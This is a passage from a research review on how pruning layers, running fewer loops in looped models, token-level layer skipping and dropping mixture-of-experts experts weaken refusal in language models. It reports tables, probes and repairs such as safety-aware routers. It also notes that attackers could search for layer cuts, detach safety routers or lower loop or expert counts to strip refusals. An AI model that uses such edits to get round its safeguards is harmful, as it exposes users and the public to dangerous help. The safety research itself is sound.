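For removal, direct measurements exist. Azizi and colleagues removed layers from two dense models to find out whether the loss of refusal they had seen in looped models was a general effect of doing less computation. As in their other tests, they counted only coherent answers when measuring safety. These are the results for Qwen3-1.7B, which has 28 layers:

| Layers kept | Share of coherent answers | Maths accuracy | Refusal gap | Harmful compliance |
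|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 0.996 | 0.733 | 0.750 | 0.089 |
| 27 | 0.981 | 0.633 | 0.731 | 0.098 |
| 26 | 0.350 | 0.458 | 0.670 | 0.143 |
| 24 | 0.142 | 0.058 | 0.443 | 0.270 |

With two layers removed, the model kept 0.625 of its maths accuracy and 0.894 of its refusal gap, a difference of 0.269 (95% interval 0.075 to 0.468). Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct showed a similar difference of 0.297 after losing one layer. Azizi and colleagues conclude that refusal is the last ability a dense model loses and the first a looped model loses.

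One weakness of this comparison is that the refusal gap covers only coherent answers, while the maths score covers all 120 problems, including those where the model wrote nonsense. With two layers removed, only 91 of the 260 answers to harmful prompts were coherent. Refusals may also be more likely to pass a check for repetition because they are usually short. The small sample affects the harmful compliance rate too, which rose from 0.089 to 0.143 even though the number of coherent harmful answers fell from 23 to 13. The results with one layer removed are more reliable, since 98% of the answers were coherent. Neither safety measure changed much in that case.

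Dhoka and colleagues provide a second test with deeper cuts. They report a balanced safety score S, the average of the refusal rate on unsafe prompts and the answer rate on harmless ones, so the refusal gap is 2S − 1. To correct for chance, they subtract 0.5 from the score before comparing the pruned model with the original. The corrected score is therefore the share of the refusal gap that survives pruning. The table compares it with the surviving shares of two other abilities.

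| Model | Layers removed | Maths | Instruction following | Refusal gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2 of 16 | 0.07 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 7 of 28 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.37 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 4 of 24 | 0.06 | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 2 of 16 | 0.02 | 0.66 | 0.64 |

Refusal outlasted maths in all four models, which supports Azizi and colleagues. But maths is one of the first abilities to break, so almost any behaviour looks robust by comparison. Refusal survived about as well as instruction following in three models and better in Qwen. Together, the two studies suggest that removing layers from a dense model damages refusal at roughly the same rate as the model's general ability to do what a prompt asks.

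The raw refusal rates look more alarming, with the four models refusing between 66% and 97% of unsafe prompts before pruning and between 29% and 51% afterwards. Both studies tested Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, and they seem to disagree about it. Azizi and colleagues found that after the model lost six layers, all its coherent answers to harmful prompts were refusals, but only 60 of its 260 answers were coherent. If the incoherent answers count as failures to refuse, its refusal rate is 23%, slightly below the range reported by Dhoka and colleagues, whose study searched all answers for refusal phrases and did not check whether the others contained real help. Much of the drop they measured may come from broken text, although the two groups also used different prompts.

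The same problem affects the most striking figures. *SafeDepth*, a study of adaptive computation, includes for comparison two versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct compressed from 32 layers to 24. One was made with ShortGPT, which removes layers, and the other with LaCo, which merges them.

| Measure | Full model | ShortGPT | LaCo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers, WildJailbreak | 8.3% | 60.4% | 41.7% |
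| Unsafe answers, HarmBench | 3.8% | 70.4% | 20.8% |
| Unsafe answers, HarmBench with human-written jailbreaks | 9.0% | 87.0% | 62.9% |
| Unsafe answers, JailbreakBench attacks | 4.5% | 65.5% | 43.5% |
| Unsafe answers, StrongREJECT | 0.3% | 73.2% | 25.9% |
| Refusals of harmless prompts, XSTest | 4.4% | 76.8% | 46.4% |
| Answers that loop, WildJailbreak | 0% | 97.9% | 88.5% |
| Maths accuracy, GSM8K | 70.4% | 2.1% | 2.6% |

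The last three rows make it doubtful that compression stripped the model's safeguards, though the first five alone would suggest it. Nearly all the ShortGPT model's answers to WildJailbreak prompts got stuck repeating themselves, so at least 96% of its unsafe answers there must have been loops. For the LaCo model, the figure is at least 72%. Neither model solved any of the programming problems. An automatic judge also classified 77% of the ShortGPT model's answers to harmless XSTest prompts as refusals, which would be odd for a model that had simply become willing to answer anything. A looping answer can still contain something harmful before it starts to repeat, so the figures don't show that the compressed models are safe. The models no longer refuse reliably, but it remains unclear how often they give real help.

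Judges can also err in the other direction, by counting a broken model's output as refusals. When Azizi and colleagues kept only a quarter of Qwen3-1.7B's layers, their judge recorded refusals on 95% of harmful prompts and 99% of harmless ones. The model could no longer solve a single maths problem, so caution is an unlikely explanation for these rates.

None of these tests produced a dense model that still worked well and had stopped refusing. But the researchers tried only a few cuts per model, chosen for compression or as a control. Zhao, Li and colleagues found runs of layers whose deletion turned refusals into harmful answers in the experiments in the previous section, and an adaptive attacker could search for such cuts.

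### Pruning methods that protect refusal

Several methods try to preserve or strengthen refusals during pruning. They work only if the person pruning the model uses them, so they can help a deployer who wants a smaller model with its safeguards intact, but they don't protect against an attacker.

The data used to train a model after pruning can greatly change how often it refuses. Dhoka and colleagues call this training healing and tested it on Qwen2.5-1.5B. The original model refused 97% of unsafe prompts and 51% of harmless ones. Healing on an even mixture that included safety examples reproduced this overcautious behaviour. Another mixture, chosen by an algorithm to restore as much overall ability as possible, contained no safety examples, and the resulting model refused 50% of unsafe prompts and 6% of harmless ones. This model had recovered about 60% of its original scores for instruction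 following and function calling, so broken text is a less likely explanation for its lower refusal rates than it is for the unhealed models. The gap between refusal rates on unsafe and harmless prompts barely moved, from 0.46 to 0.44, so a deployer who checked only the gap would miss that the model now refused only about half as many unsafe prompts.

*Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs* (Patel, Gervacio and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that protects refusal during pruning. The method removes channels, which are individual columns of the weight matrices, and updates its choice of channels as prompts arrive. It first runs a small part of the input through a few layers and compares the activity with stored records from harmful and harmless prompts. If the activity is closer to the harmful record, the method keeps the channels that were most active on harmful prompts and prunes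 among the rest. Otherwise it keeps the channels that score highest for general importance.

At a pruning ratio of 30%, this reduced the rate at which Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct failed to refuse from 0.169 to 0.092, compared with the same method without protection. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, the paper reports a reduction from 0.313 to 0.254 in its table but from 0.353 to 0.216 in its text. Both sets of figures show only partial recovery. The protection also depends on recognising a harmful prompt early, so a disguised prompt could get past it. The results don't show that the approach would work for whole layers, where the pruner has far fewer pieces to choose from and each one serves many functions.

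Pruning can also target unsafe behaviour directly. *Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (2026) reports that pruning raised the refusal rate on one set of prompts from 55.7% to 93.2%. The pruned model processed unsafe prompts much as before, but it gave a lower probability to the first token of an unsafe answer and a higher one to standard refusal phrases. This suggests that the method changed how the model responds to harmful requests but not how it understands them. However, the higher refusal rate alone does not show whether the model also became overcautious.

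Which layers seem redundant may also depend on the text used to measure them. Shrestha and colleagues computed Block Influence on general web text, where a model rarely has reason to refuse, so a layer that mainly affects refusals could easily get a low score. *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) examines this dependence for methods that remove individual weights, using one calibration set meant to preserve safety and another meant to preserve usefulness. A similar comparison for whole layers would show whether adding harmful prompts to the sample is enough to keep the layers needed for refusal.

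## Running fewer loops in models that reuse their layers

A looped model applies one block of layers several times, feeding the output of each pass into the next. Running fewer loops removes part of the computation without changing any weights. In the dense models of the previous section, removing layers degraded refusal about as much as the ability to follow instructions. In looped models, refusal seems to fail before the ability to follow instructions does.

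### How a looped model works

If h(k) is the residual stream after k loops, x is the prompt and f is the repeated block, one more loop gives

h(k+1) = f(h(k), x)

After the last loop, an output layer predicts the next token. The block uses the same weights in every loop and its output has the same shape as its input, so whoever runs the model can choose any number of loops.

The toy network from the first section can serve as the repeated block. One loop takes its state from (4, 0) to (6, 8), and a second takes it to (17, 28). If the network declined requests whenever the first number in its final state was above 10, it would decline after two loops and answer after one, with the same weights.

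*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presented Ouro, a family of models that repeat their whole stack of layers. The 1.4-billion-parameter model has 24 layers and the 2.6-billion-parameter model has 48. The developers trained both with four loops, so each token passes through 96 or 192 layers in total. Each size comes in a base version and a Thinking version, which received extra training in reasoning.

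Huginn-0125, a 3.5-billion-parameter model introduced in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025), repeats only its middle layers. It has two entry layers, four repeated layers and two exit layers, so a run with r loops uses 2 + 4r + 2 layers, or 132 for 32 loops. During training, the researchers drew the number of loops at random, with an average of 32, so that the model would work with many different loop counts.

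Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2026) explain in *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* that the two families also treat the prompt differently. Huginn's block receives the prompt again at every loop, as in the formula above. Ouro's block receives it only once, as the starting state, so its update is just h(k+1) = f(h(k)). The state must therefore carry any information about the prompt that later loops use.

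### Why deployers change the number of loops

Each extra loop runs the whole block again, which adds to the time per token, and *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) notes that standard software also stores a separate set of intermediate results for every loop. Later loops help less. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, Zhu and colleagues measured 41.2% for the base Ouro-1.4B with one loop, 60.4% with two, 66.7% with three and 67.5% with four. An operator who drops the fourth loop therefore saves about a quarter of the computation and loses only 0.8 points.

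Ouro can also decide for itself when to stop. After each loop, a small component called the exit gate estimates a probability λ of stopping there. The model stops at the first loop k for which

1 − (1 − λ₁)(1 − λ₂)…(1 − λₖ) ≥ q

The operator sets the threshold q. If λ is 0.3 at every loop, the left side is 0.30 after one loop and 0.51 after two. A threshold of 0.5 stops the model after two loops, and a threshold of 0.25 stops it after one.

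Zhu and colleagues ran Ouro with one to eight loops on 330 harmful prompts and found that its answers became less harmful with more loops. The improvement continued beyond the four loops used in training, where benchmark scores were already falling. They present this as an advantage of looping, but it also implies that an operator who runs fewer loops gives up some safety. Their harmfulness score covered only harmful prompts, so the improvement could reflect either better judgement or a general reluctance to answer.

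### The measurement method

Azizi and colleagues tested the four Ouro models and Huginn-0125 with 260 harmful and 200 harmless prompts from public collections. A hundred of the harmful prompts have a harmless counterpart on the same topic, so topic alone does not separate the two sets. The researchers used Qwen3Guard-Gen-4B to classify whether each answer was harmful and whether it was a refusal, and supplemented this with a search for common refusal phrases. They measured ability on 120 problems from GSM8K.

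To filter out broken text, they discarded an answer if more than 25% of its three-word sequences had already appeared in it, or if more than 2% of its neighbouring word pairs were the same word twice. For example, "buy the card" written three times would fail because four of its seven three-word sequences are repeats. The filter cannot catch fluent text that misses the point of the prompt. Olszowiec and colleagues found such answers with a different disturbance, random noise in Ouro-1.4B's starting state. At one noise level, refusals of safety prompts fell from 73% to 25%, but only 12 of the 73 answers that changed followed the harmful request, while another 24 answered a harmless misreading of it.

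Azizi and colleagues measured safety in four ways:

- In plain generation, the model writes an answer of up to 512 tokens.
- In the forced-answer test, the researchers cut off the model's reasoning at a set length and score only the answer that follows. Otherwise a model might still be reasoning when its tokens run out.
- In the equal-length test, they shorten all answers to a prompt to the length of the shortest one, so that longer answers at some loop counts cannot explain a difference.
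- The text-free test involves no writing. The researchers compare the probability the model gives to a sentence that begins to comply with the probability it gives to a fixed refusal.

### What happened with fewer loops

The table shows plain-generation results for three of the Ouro models. The safety figures cover only the answers that passed the filter.

| Model | Loops | Answers to harmful prompts kept | Maths accuracy | Refusal gap | Harmful compliance |
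|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-1.4B | 4 | 0.923 | 0.783 | 0.737 | 0.079 |
| | 2 | 0.881 | 0.700 | 0.565 | 0.236 |
| | 1 | 0.585 | 0.433 | 0.264 | 0.270 |
| Ouro-1.4B-Thinking | 4 | 1.000 | 0.775 | 0.827 | 0.038 |
| | 2 | 0.992 | 0.692 | 0.644 | 0.205 |
| | 1 | 0.377 | 0.308 | 0.133 | 0.622 |
| Ouro-2.6B-Thinking | 4 | 1.000 | 0.800 | 0.834 | 0.035 |
| | 2 | 1.000 | 0.783 | 0.801 | 0.054 |
| | 1 | 0.962 | 0.517 | 0.463 | 0.344 |

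In the central result, Ouro-1.4B-Thinking's maths accuracy fell from 0.775 to 0.692 when it ran with two loops, while its harmful compliance rose from 0.038 to 0.205, or from 10 answers to 53. Almost every answer was coherent, so broken text cannot explain the rise. Harmful compliance also rose from 0.019 to 0.178 in the equal-length test, from 0.027 to 0.163 with a larger judge from the same family, and from 0.068 to 0.210 when the model chose its words with some randomness.

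Azizi and colleagues report that the model kept 89% of its accuracy while harmful compliance became 5.3 times more common. This comparison exaggerates the contrast because harmful compliance started near zero. On a common scale, the model kept 89% of its maths accuracy and 78% of its refusal gap. With only 120 maths problems, the difference between those two percentages could be due to chance, but the rise in harmful compliance is far too large for that. The model still refused 70.5% of harmful prompts.

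With one loop, refusal fell further behind maths accuracy. The share of the refusal gap kept minus the share of maths accuracy kept was −0.237 for Ouro-1.4B-Thinking (95% interval −0.430 to −0.046), −0.194 for Ouro-1.4B (−0.406 to 0.017) and −0.090 for Ouro-2.6B-Thinking (−0.250 to 0.072). Only the first interval excludes zero, so the evidence that refusal declines faster than maths is firm for that model alone. That result also rests on few answers, since the filter kept only 98 of the 260 answers to harmful prompts. Without the filter, the figures for the two smaller models were −0.446 and −0.428 and both intervals excluded zero, so the filter did not create the difference.

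The order also depends on which ability is measured. Zhu and colleagues tested Ouro-1.4B-Thinking on harder problems. With two loops, its score on the 2025 AIME, a competition for strong school mathematicians, fell from 46.3% to 25.0%, and its score on SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, fell from 47.4% to 33.1%. The model kept 54% and 70% of these scores, less than the 78% it kept of its refusal gap. An operator who checks quality with easy problems could miss the loss of refusal. But the results on harder problems suggest that fewer loops would also make the model worse at harmful tasks that need long reasoning.

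Ouro-2.6B-Thinking is the most robust of the three. With two loops, its harmful compliance rose only from 9 answers to 14, and refusal clearly weakened only with a single loop. The text-free test, which measures how far the balance of log-probability between complying and refusing moves toward complying, detected no effect on this model. Between four loops and one, the shift on harmful prompts minus the shift on harmless ones was −0.020, with an interval from −0.065 to 0.026. The difference was 0.303 for Ouro-1.4B-Thinking and 0.246 for Ouro-1.4B, with both intervals above zero.

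This disagreement does not invalidate the evidence from Ouro-2.6B-Thinking's written answers with one loop, 96% of which were coherent. The text-free test is a poor guide to how a model behaves in absolute terms. With all four loops, Ouro-1.4B preferred the complying sentence on 89.5% of harmful prompts, yet it refused nearly as large a share when it wrote its own answers. The three tests that generate text agree more closely with each other. For any one model, their refusal gaps differed by at most 0.035 with two or more loops, but by up to 0.156 with one loop.

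### Other models and an independent test

The fourth Ouro model, the base version of Ouro-2.6B, showed a similar loss in the equal-length test. Its refusal gap fell from 0.685 with three loops to 0.303 with one, and harmful compliance rose from 0.117 to 0.361. However, compliance was lower with two loops (0.090) than with three, so safety did not improve with every added loop.

Huginn-0125 was not very safe as released, with a harmful compliance of 0.455 at 32 loops, so Azizi and colleagues gave it safety training at the final loop. This lowered harmful compliance to 0.031 at 32 loops. It was still only 0.040 at eight loops but reached 0.194 at four, so an operator could remove three quarters of the loops with little loss of safety. Running fewer than eight loops may also be unattractive because the model predicts text less well. When Olszowiec and colleagues ran the released model for 16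 loops, it needed 8 to 10 of them to achieve 95% of its improvement in predicting text.

*Safe at One Loop, Risky at Another* (Wang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) independently tested Ouro with four collections of harmful prompts and a different judge. The base Ouro-1.4B gave harmful answers to 24.4% of prompts with four loops, 26.9% with three, 39.3% with two and 25.9% with one. This supports the finding that two loops are less safe than four, but not that safety declines steadily as loops are removed. For the base Ouro-2.6B, two loops gave the lowest rate, 21.7%, and one loop the highest, 41.1%. The two studies' results also differed on adversarial prompts. Azizi and colleagues found that running fewer loops made such prompts more effective, while Wang and colleagues, who used other kinds of attack, often found more harmful answers with more loops.

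### A refusal direction that has not settled

Zhu and colleagues suggested that a model with few loops has trouble telling harmful requests from harmless ones. They plotted the model's states in two dimensions and saw the two groups separate as the number of loops increased, with most unsafe answers near the boundary. But a two-dimensional plot discards most of the state, while a probe can use all of it.

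Azizi and colleagues trained probes on the states after each loop and scored the probes by AUC, the probability that a probe ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, where 0.5 is chance. After a single loop, the probes already scored at least 0.960. This is less surprising given that one loop of the smallest Ouro passes through 24 layers.

The researchers then used refused and answered prompts to compute the refusal direction after each loop, and measured its cosine similarity to the direction after four loops.

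| Model | Probe AUC, 1 loop | Probe AUC, 4 loops | Cosine with final direction, 1 loop | Cosine with final direction, 2 loops | Refusal gap kept, 1 loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-1.4B | 0.960 | 0.982 | 0.412 | 0.801 | 36% |
| Ouro-1.4B-Thinking | 0.967 | 0.986 | 0.486 | 0.910 | 16% |
| Ouro-2.6B-Thinking | 0.982 | 0.989 | 0.842 | 0.965 | 56% |

A cosine of 0.412 means that if the average states for the two groups of prompts differ by one unit after the first loop, only 0.412 of a unit lies along the final refusal direction. That direction therefore separates harmful from harmless prompts in the one-loop states less well than a probe fitted to those states, with an AUC of 0.880 against 0.960 in Ouro-1.4B. On this account, the one-loop states already encode that a request is harmful, but in a form that the output layer does not yet turn into a refusal. Azizi and colleagues propose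 that this happens because safety training at the last loop requires the refusal direction only there.

To test whether the direction causes refusals, the researchers changed the states directly. Suppressing the direction with all four loops running removed most refusals in Ouro-1.4B, but the two Thinking models still refused most harmful prompts. The researchers also added the direction to the one-loop state of Ouro-1.4B-Thinking, which raised the refusal gap from −0.170 to 0.220. A random direction of the same length raised it to −0.050, so part of the improvement was not specific to refusal. In the other two models, adding the direction increased refusals of both harmful and harmless prompts and hardly changed the gap.

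The causal evidence is therefore strong for Ouro-1.4B in one test and for Ouro-1.4B-Thinking in the other, but no model passed both convincingly. The cosines also do not fully match the behaviour. Azizi and colleagues point out that the model whose direction settles earliest, Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, keeps the most refusal. But Ouro-1.4B has a lower cosine than Ouro-1.4B-Thinking and keeps more than twice the share of its refusal gap. The explanation fits one loop better than two. With two loops, the direction in Ouro-1.4B-Thinking has a cosine of 0.910 with the final one, yet the model already gives harmful help five times as often.

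One reason may be that a refusal depends on very few tokens. Olszowiec and colleagues found that, on average, Ouro settles on at least three quarters of the tokens in its answers during the first loop. An answer that begins with a refusal usually continues as one, so later loops can change the whole reply by changing only its opening words.

### Two repairs that need no retraining

The exit gate does not solve the problem by itself, because it gives harmful and harmless requests almost the same number of loops. At the setting that stops earliest in Ouro-1.4B-Thinking, the gate ran an average of 2.44 loops for harmful prompts and 2.40 for harmless ones. Across all models and thresholds, the difference never exceeded 0.058 of a loop. This is unsurprising, because Zhu and colleagues trained the gate to continue when another loop would improve next-token prediction, whether or not the request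 was harmful.

The gate did better than this suggests in one case. At the setting that stops earliest, Ouro-1.4B used 46% of the full computation and kept a refusal gap of 0.703, close to the 0.712 it had with all four loops. Azizi and colleagues estimate that a fixed number of loops using the same computation would give a gap of 0.466. All of these figures are from before filtering. The gate can stop at a different loop for each token, so it may have run extra loops on the few tokens that determine whether the model refuses or answers. In the two Thinking models, the gate's refusal gap was within 0.05 of the gap for a fixed number of loops.

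The other repair is to choose the number of loops for each request. Azizi and colleagues first used the recorded answers to pick, for every prompt, the lowest loop count that gave the right behaviour. With these choices, Ouro-1.4B would reach a refusal gap of 0.896 using an average of only 1.52 loops. This gap is an upper limit because it takes the best of four attempts at each prompt.

A real system would have to choose a loop count before seeing the answers. The researchers simulated one that knows for certain which prompts are harmful and uses one loop count for those and another for harmless ones. For Ouro-1.4B, its refusal gap ranged from 0.060 below to 0.111 above that of using the same loop count for all prompts. The refusal rates show why it gains so little. With three loops for harmful prompts and one for harmless ones, the model would refuse 0.846 of the harmful prompts and 0.400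 of the harmless ones, a gap of 0.446. Using two loops for all prompts takes slightly less compute and gives a gap of 0.565, because the model refuses far fewer harmless prompts. An operator with a classifier good enough to sort prompts this way could also use it to refuse the harmful ones directly.

Azizi and colleagues found a repair that works, but it changes the training. They applied safety training at randomly chosen loop counts, a method that a later section covers.

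### Deployers, attackers and larger models

The study tests loop counts that a deployer might plausibly choose. The exit gate does not select the lowest ones by itself, and it averaged about two loops even at the earliest-exit setting tested. The risk therefore comes mainly from operators who set a low loop count.

Reducing the number of loops takes an attacker little effort, since it needs no training data or search, but the gain is limited. Ouro-1.4B-Thinking still refuses most harmful requests at the setting where it remains fairly capable, and it solves less than a third of grade-school maths problems at the setting where it refuses few. The experiment gives little evidence about combining fewer loops with other edits, such as removing or reordering layers within the repeated block.

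The models have between 1.4 and 3.5 billion parameters, and nobody knows whether the effect persists in much larger ones. The larger Ouro looks safer than the smaller one when each runs half its loops, but its block is also twice as deep. One loop of Ouro-2.6B-Thinking and two loops of Ouro-1.4B-Thinking both pass a token through 48 layers, and at that depth the larger model's harmful compliance is higher (0.344 against 0.205). Refusal may therefore depend more on the share of its trained loops that a model completes than on the number of layers it runs.

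## Skipping layers token by token and adding new paths

Removing a layer or running fewer loops usually changes every token's path in the same way. Adaptive computation lets each token take its own path, so a model can do less work on easy tokens than on hard ones. It preserves ordinary abilities much better than removing a fixed set of layers does, but it can still weaken refusal considerably.

### How a router chooses layers

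Luo, Wang and Yan (2025) presented FlexiDepth in *Adaptive Layer-skipping in Pre-trained LLMs*. They added a router and an adapter to each of the last 16 of the 32 layers in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The router is a small network that takes a token's state and computes a score between 0 and 1. If the score is above a threshold, the token goes through the layer as usual. Otherwise it skips attention and goes through the adapter, a much smaller substitute for the feed-forward part.

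When a token skips a layer, FlexiDepth still computes the token's key and value vectors for that layer. Attention uses these vectors to carry information from each token to later ones, so later tokens can still attend to the token that skipped.

The original weights stay frozen. Training changes only the routers and adapters, and it minimises

loss = prediction error + α × average over tokens of (g₁ + g₂ + … )²

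The sum in brackets approximates the number of layers a token uses. Because this sum is squared, going from 16 layers to 15 lowers the penalty by 31, while going from 8 to 7 lowers it by only 15. The penalty therefore favors skipping most strongly for tokens that use the most layers, while the prediction error discourages skipping layers that a token needs. The training data were general instructions and answers, and the loss has no term for refusing harmful requests.

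FlexiDepth kept 100.7% of the original model's average score on six benchmarks while skipping an average of eight layers, whereas removing eight fixed layers with ShortGPT kept 32.0%. The FlexiDepth figure combines several trained versions, because the researchers chose a version for each task that skipped about eight layers on it. FlexiDepth used about 22 layers per token to copy a paragraph and about 30 to continue one.

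*DiffSkip* (Luo, Wang and Yan, 2025) is a related method that skips only feed-forward parts. Its router uses the attention part's output to predict whether the feed-forward part is worth running. With eight feed-forward parts skipped, the model kept 91.3% of its original performance.

Skipping layers does not automatically save time. *Average-Depth Variable Execution via Request-Local Token Routing* (2026) tested a FlexiDepth model that ran 89% of its layers on average and found this 1.94% slower than running all of them. *vSkipper* (2026) describes serving software designed to make skipping layers save time.

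### What skipping does to refusal

*SafeDepth* compares these models with the full Llama model and presents a safer router, also called SafeDepth. The table includes a third method, Router-Tuning, in a version that skips whole layers of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Unsafe answers, WildJailbreak | Unsafe answers, HarmBench | Unsafe answers, human-written jailbreaks | Harmless prompts refused, WildJailbreak | Harmless prompts refused, XSTest | Maths accuracy |
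|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Llama | 8.33 | 3.77 | 9.00 | 21.88 | 4.40 | 70.36 |
| FlexiDepth | 41.67 | 11.95 | 55.44 | 5.47 | 12.00 | 65.66 |
| DiffSkip | 31.25 | 11.95 | 45.56 | 7.81 | 12.00 | 63.28 |
| SafeDepth | 30.21 | 5.72 | 25.25 | 8.59 | 4.00 | 66.64 |
| Full Qwen | 52.08 | 4.40 | 38.25 | 0.00 | 4.00 | 70.74 |
| Router-Tuning | 72.92 | 81.13 | 63.94 | 0.00 | 1.60 | 72.02 |

The WildJailbreak rates are consistent with 8 unsafe answers to 96 harmful prompts for the full Llama model and 40 for FlexiDepth. Only 4% of FlexiDepth's answers got stuck in a loop, so broken text explains little of the increase. DiffSkip's 30 unsafe answers are harder to interpret because 92% of its answers looped, much like those of the compressed models discussed earlier.

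FlexiDepth's safety losses are mostly on disguised requests. On StrongREJECT, a set of 313 plainly worded harmful requests, its unsafe answers rose only from one to five. It also refused fewer of the harmless WildJailbreak prompts, so part of the change is that it answers prompts in that style more often, whether or not they are harmful. But it also became worse at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones. The gap between its refusal rates on the two fell from 0.70 to 0.53, by a rough estimate that counts every safe answer to a harmful prompt as a refusal.

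Router-Tuning is a more extreme case, raising the share of unsafe answers to HarmBench prompts from 4% to 81%. Maths accuracy rose slightly, and only 2% of answers on WildJailbreak looped. But the MMLU score fell from 73.6% to 55.5%, so other abilities did suffer. Still, none of the fixed-removal tests produced a dense model like this one, which can write coherent answers and solve maths problems but has mostly stopped refusing.

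### Restoring the skipped layers

To find out when skipping causes damage, the researchers turned FlexiDepth's skipped layers back on while it processed the prompt, while it generated the answer, or in both phases. All figures are percentages.

| Phase with all layers running | Unsafe answers, WildJailbreak | Unsafe answers, HarmBench | Harmless prompts refused, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 41.67 | 11.9 | 12.0 |
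| Prompt processing | 9.6 | 5.0 | 27.6 |
| Answer generation | 36.4 | 13.2 | 4.8 |
| Both | 7.6 | 5.0 | 7.2 |

Restoring the layers for the prompt removed most of the unsafe answers but also made the model overcautious, while restoring them for the answer did little. The restored WildJailbreak rates don't correspond to whole numbers of answers out of 96, so the first row may come from a different sample, but that could hardly explain a difference this large.

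There are two likely reasons the prompt matters more. First, the state of the last prompt token determines the first token of the answer, and the opening words matter as much here as in looped models. Second, the model computes the prompt's keys and values once and reuses them for every token it writes. If skipping layers has distorted them, running every layer during the answer does not correct them.

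The researchers then restored one layer at a time. The rate of unsafe answers on WildJailbreak started at 50.0%. Restoring either of two layers for the prompt reduced it to 21.9%, restoring a third reduced it to 46.9%, and restoring the last layer had no effect. These rates are consistent with a sample of as few as 32 prompts, in which case 46.9% and 50.0% differ by one answer. The evidence that some layers matter much more than others is therefore stronger than the evidence for any precise ranking.

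Restoring some layers made the answers less safe, which can happen because a layer's addition can push the state toward a refusal or away from one. Suppose a model refuses when a score reaches 3, and skipping layers has left the score at 2. If one skipped layer would add 2 and another would subtract 1, restoring only the first raises the score to 4 and the model refuses, while restoring only the second lowers it to 1. Restoring both brings the score to 3, so the model refuses.

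The damage seems to affect how the model responds to harmful prompts more than whether it recognizes them. A linear probe halfway up the model separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUC of 0.946. The model gave harmful answers to 62 of 200 harmful prompts even though a probe at a later layer had marked those 62 as dangerous. However, skipping a single later layer rarely changed the outcome. It turned a refusal into a harmful answer in six combinations of prompt and layer, while 170 refusals did not change.

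### Training the router to protect refusals

The SafeDepth method uses the same frozen Llama model but puts a router at all 32 layers. The researchers first train each adapter to imitate the output of the layer it replaces. In phase I, they train the routers and adapters on general instructions to minimise

loss = prediction error + λ₁ × divergence from the full model + λ₂ × computation used

Phase II trains only the router, using complete answers. When the current path leads to an unsafe answer, the software reverses the router's decisions at one layer for all prompt tokens and generates a new answer. If the new answer is safe, the software tests the tokens at that layer one by one to find which reversed decisions made it safe. It tries running skipped layers and skipping layers that had run, and tests combinations when no single change is enough. A change counts as successful only if the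 answer is safe, complete and free of loops.

The router then learns to score successful changes above the other candidates:

loss = −log (sum of e^score over successful changes / sum of e^score over all tested changes)

If three candidates all score 0 and one of them succeeds, the fraction is 1/3 and the loss is 1.10. Raising the successful candidate's score to 2 increases the fraction to 0.79 and reduces the loss to 0.24. Another term preserves paths that already give safe and useful answers, including answers to harmless requests.

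Phase II reduced unsafe answers on WildJailbreak from 46.8% to 30.2% and refusals of harmless XSTest prompts from 15.2% to 4.0%, while maths accuracy fell by only 1.1 points. Because Phase II changed only the router, these results are good evidence that the choice of path affects refusal separately from general ability.

SafeDepth gave unsafe answers to 30.21% of the 96 harmful WildJailbreak prompts, compared with 41.67% for FlexiDepth, the paper's main comparison. It is still much less safe than the original Llama model, which gave unsafe answers to 8.33%, but it refuses fewer harmless WildJailbreak prompts (8.59% against 21.88%). By the same rough measure as before, its refusal gap is 0.61, between FlexiDepth's 0.53 and the original's 0.70. Phase II also trained on other prompts from WildJailbreak, so the improvement on the human-written jailbreaks, from 55.44% to 25.25%, is better evidence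 that the method generalises.

The savings also depend on the task and the length of the answer, since a short refusal takes little computation to generate. SafeDepth used 30% less computation than the full model on maths problems but 35% more on WildJailbreak, where its answers were twice as long on average.

SafeDepth can help a deployer who wants to skip layers, but it does not make the model tamper-resistant. It freezes the original weights, so an owner can detach the router and adapters to recover the original Llama model, or attach a router trained without phase II. Edits can also add paths instead of bypassing layers, and *SafeDepth* cites earlier work in which extra connections between layers disrupted a model's refusals.

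### Running fewer experts

Many recent open-weight models already choose a different path for each token. In a mixture-of-experts model, many layers replace the single feed-forward part with a set of smaller networks called experts. A router scores the experts for each token, runs the k highest-scoring ones and adds their outputs, each multiplied by a weight:

output = w₁ × expert₁(x) + … + wₖ × expertₖ(x)

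An operator can lower k by changing one line of settings, which makes the model faster when it serves a few users at a time. In *SafeStart*, Baghaei Potraghloo, Shokoufa and colleagues (2026) kept about two thirds of the usual experts in nine models and tested them with 472 harmful requests, using a jailbreak that tells the model not to refuse. Harmful answers rose significantly in three models: from 46.6% to 65.0% in Qwen1.5-MoE, by 9.5 points in OLMoE and by 6.6 points in DeepSeek-V2-Lite. MMLU scores fell by at most 1.8 points. Human labellers found a smaller rise of 13.6 points in Qwen1.5-MoE when they counted only clearly harmful answers.

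Two other models, however, became safer under the same jailbreak, and Qwen1.5-MoE showed no net change on plainly worded requests. One difference between the models is whether they rescale the remaining weights after dropping an expert. If four experts have weights of 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05, dropping the last one reduces the total from 0.65 to 0.60, so the layer contributes less unless the model rescales the other weights to restore the total. All five models that do not rescale became significantly less safe at some setting. Only one of the four that rescale did, and only after its accuracy had collapsed.

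Reducing the total weight without removing any experts raised the number of harmful answers in all three affected models. Removing experts while keeping the total constant did so only in Qwen1.5-MoE. Much of the damage therefore seems to come from weakening the feed-forward contribution, and less from losing particular experts.

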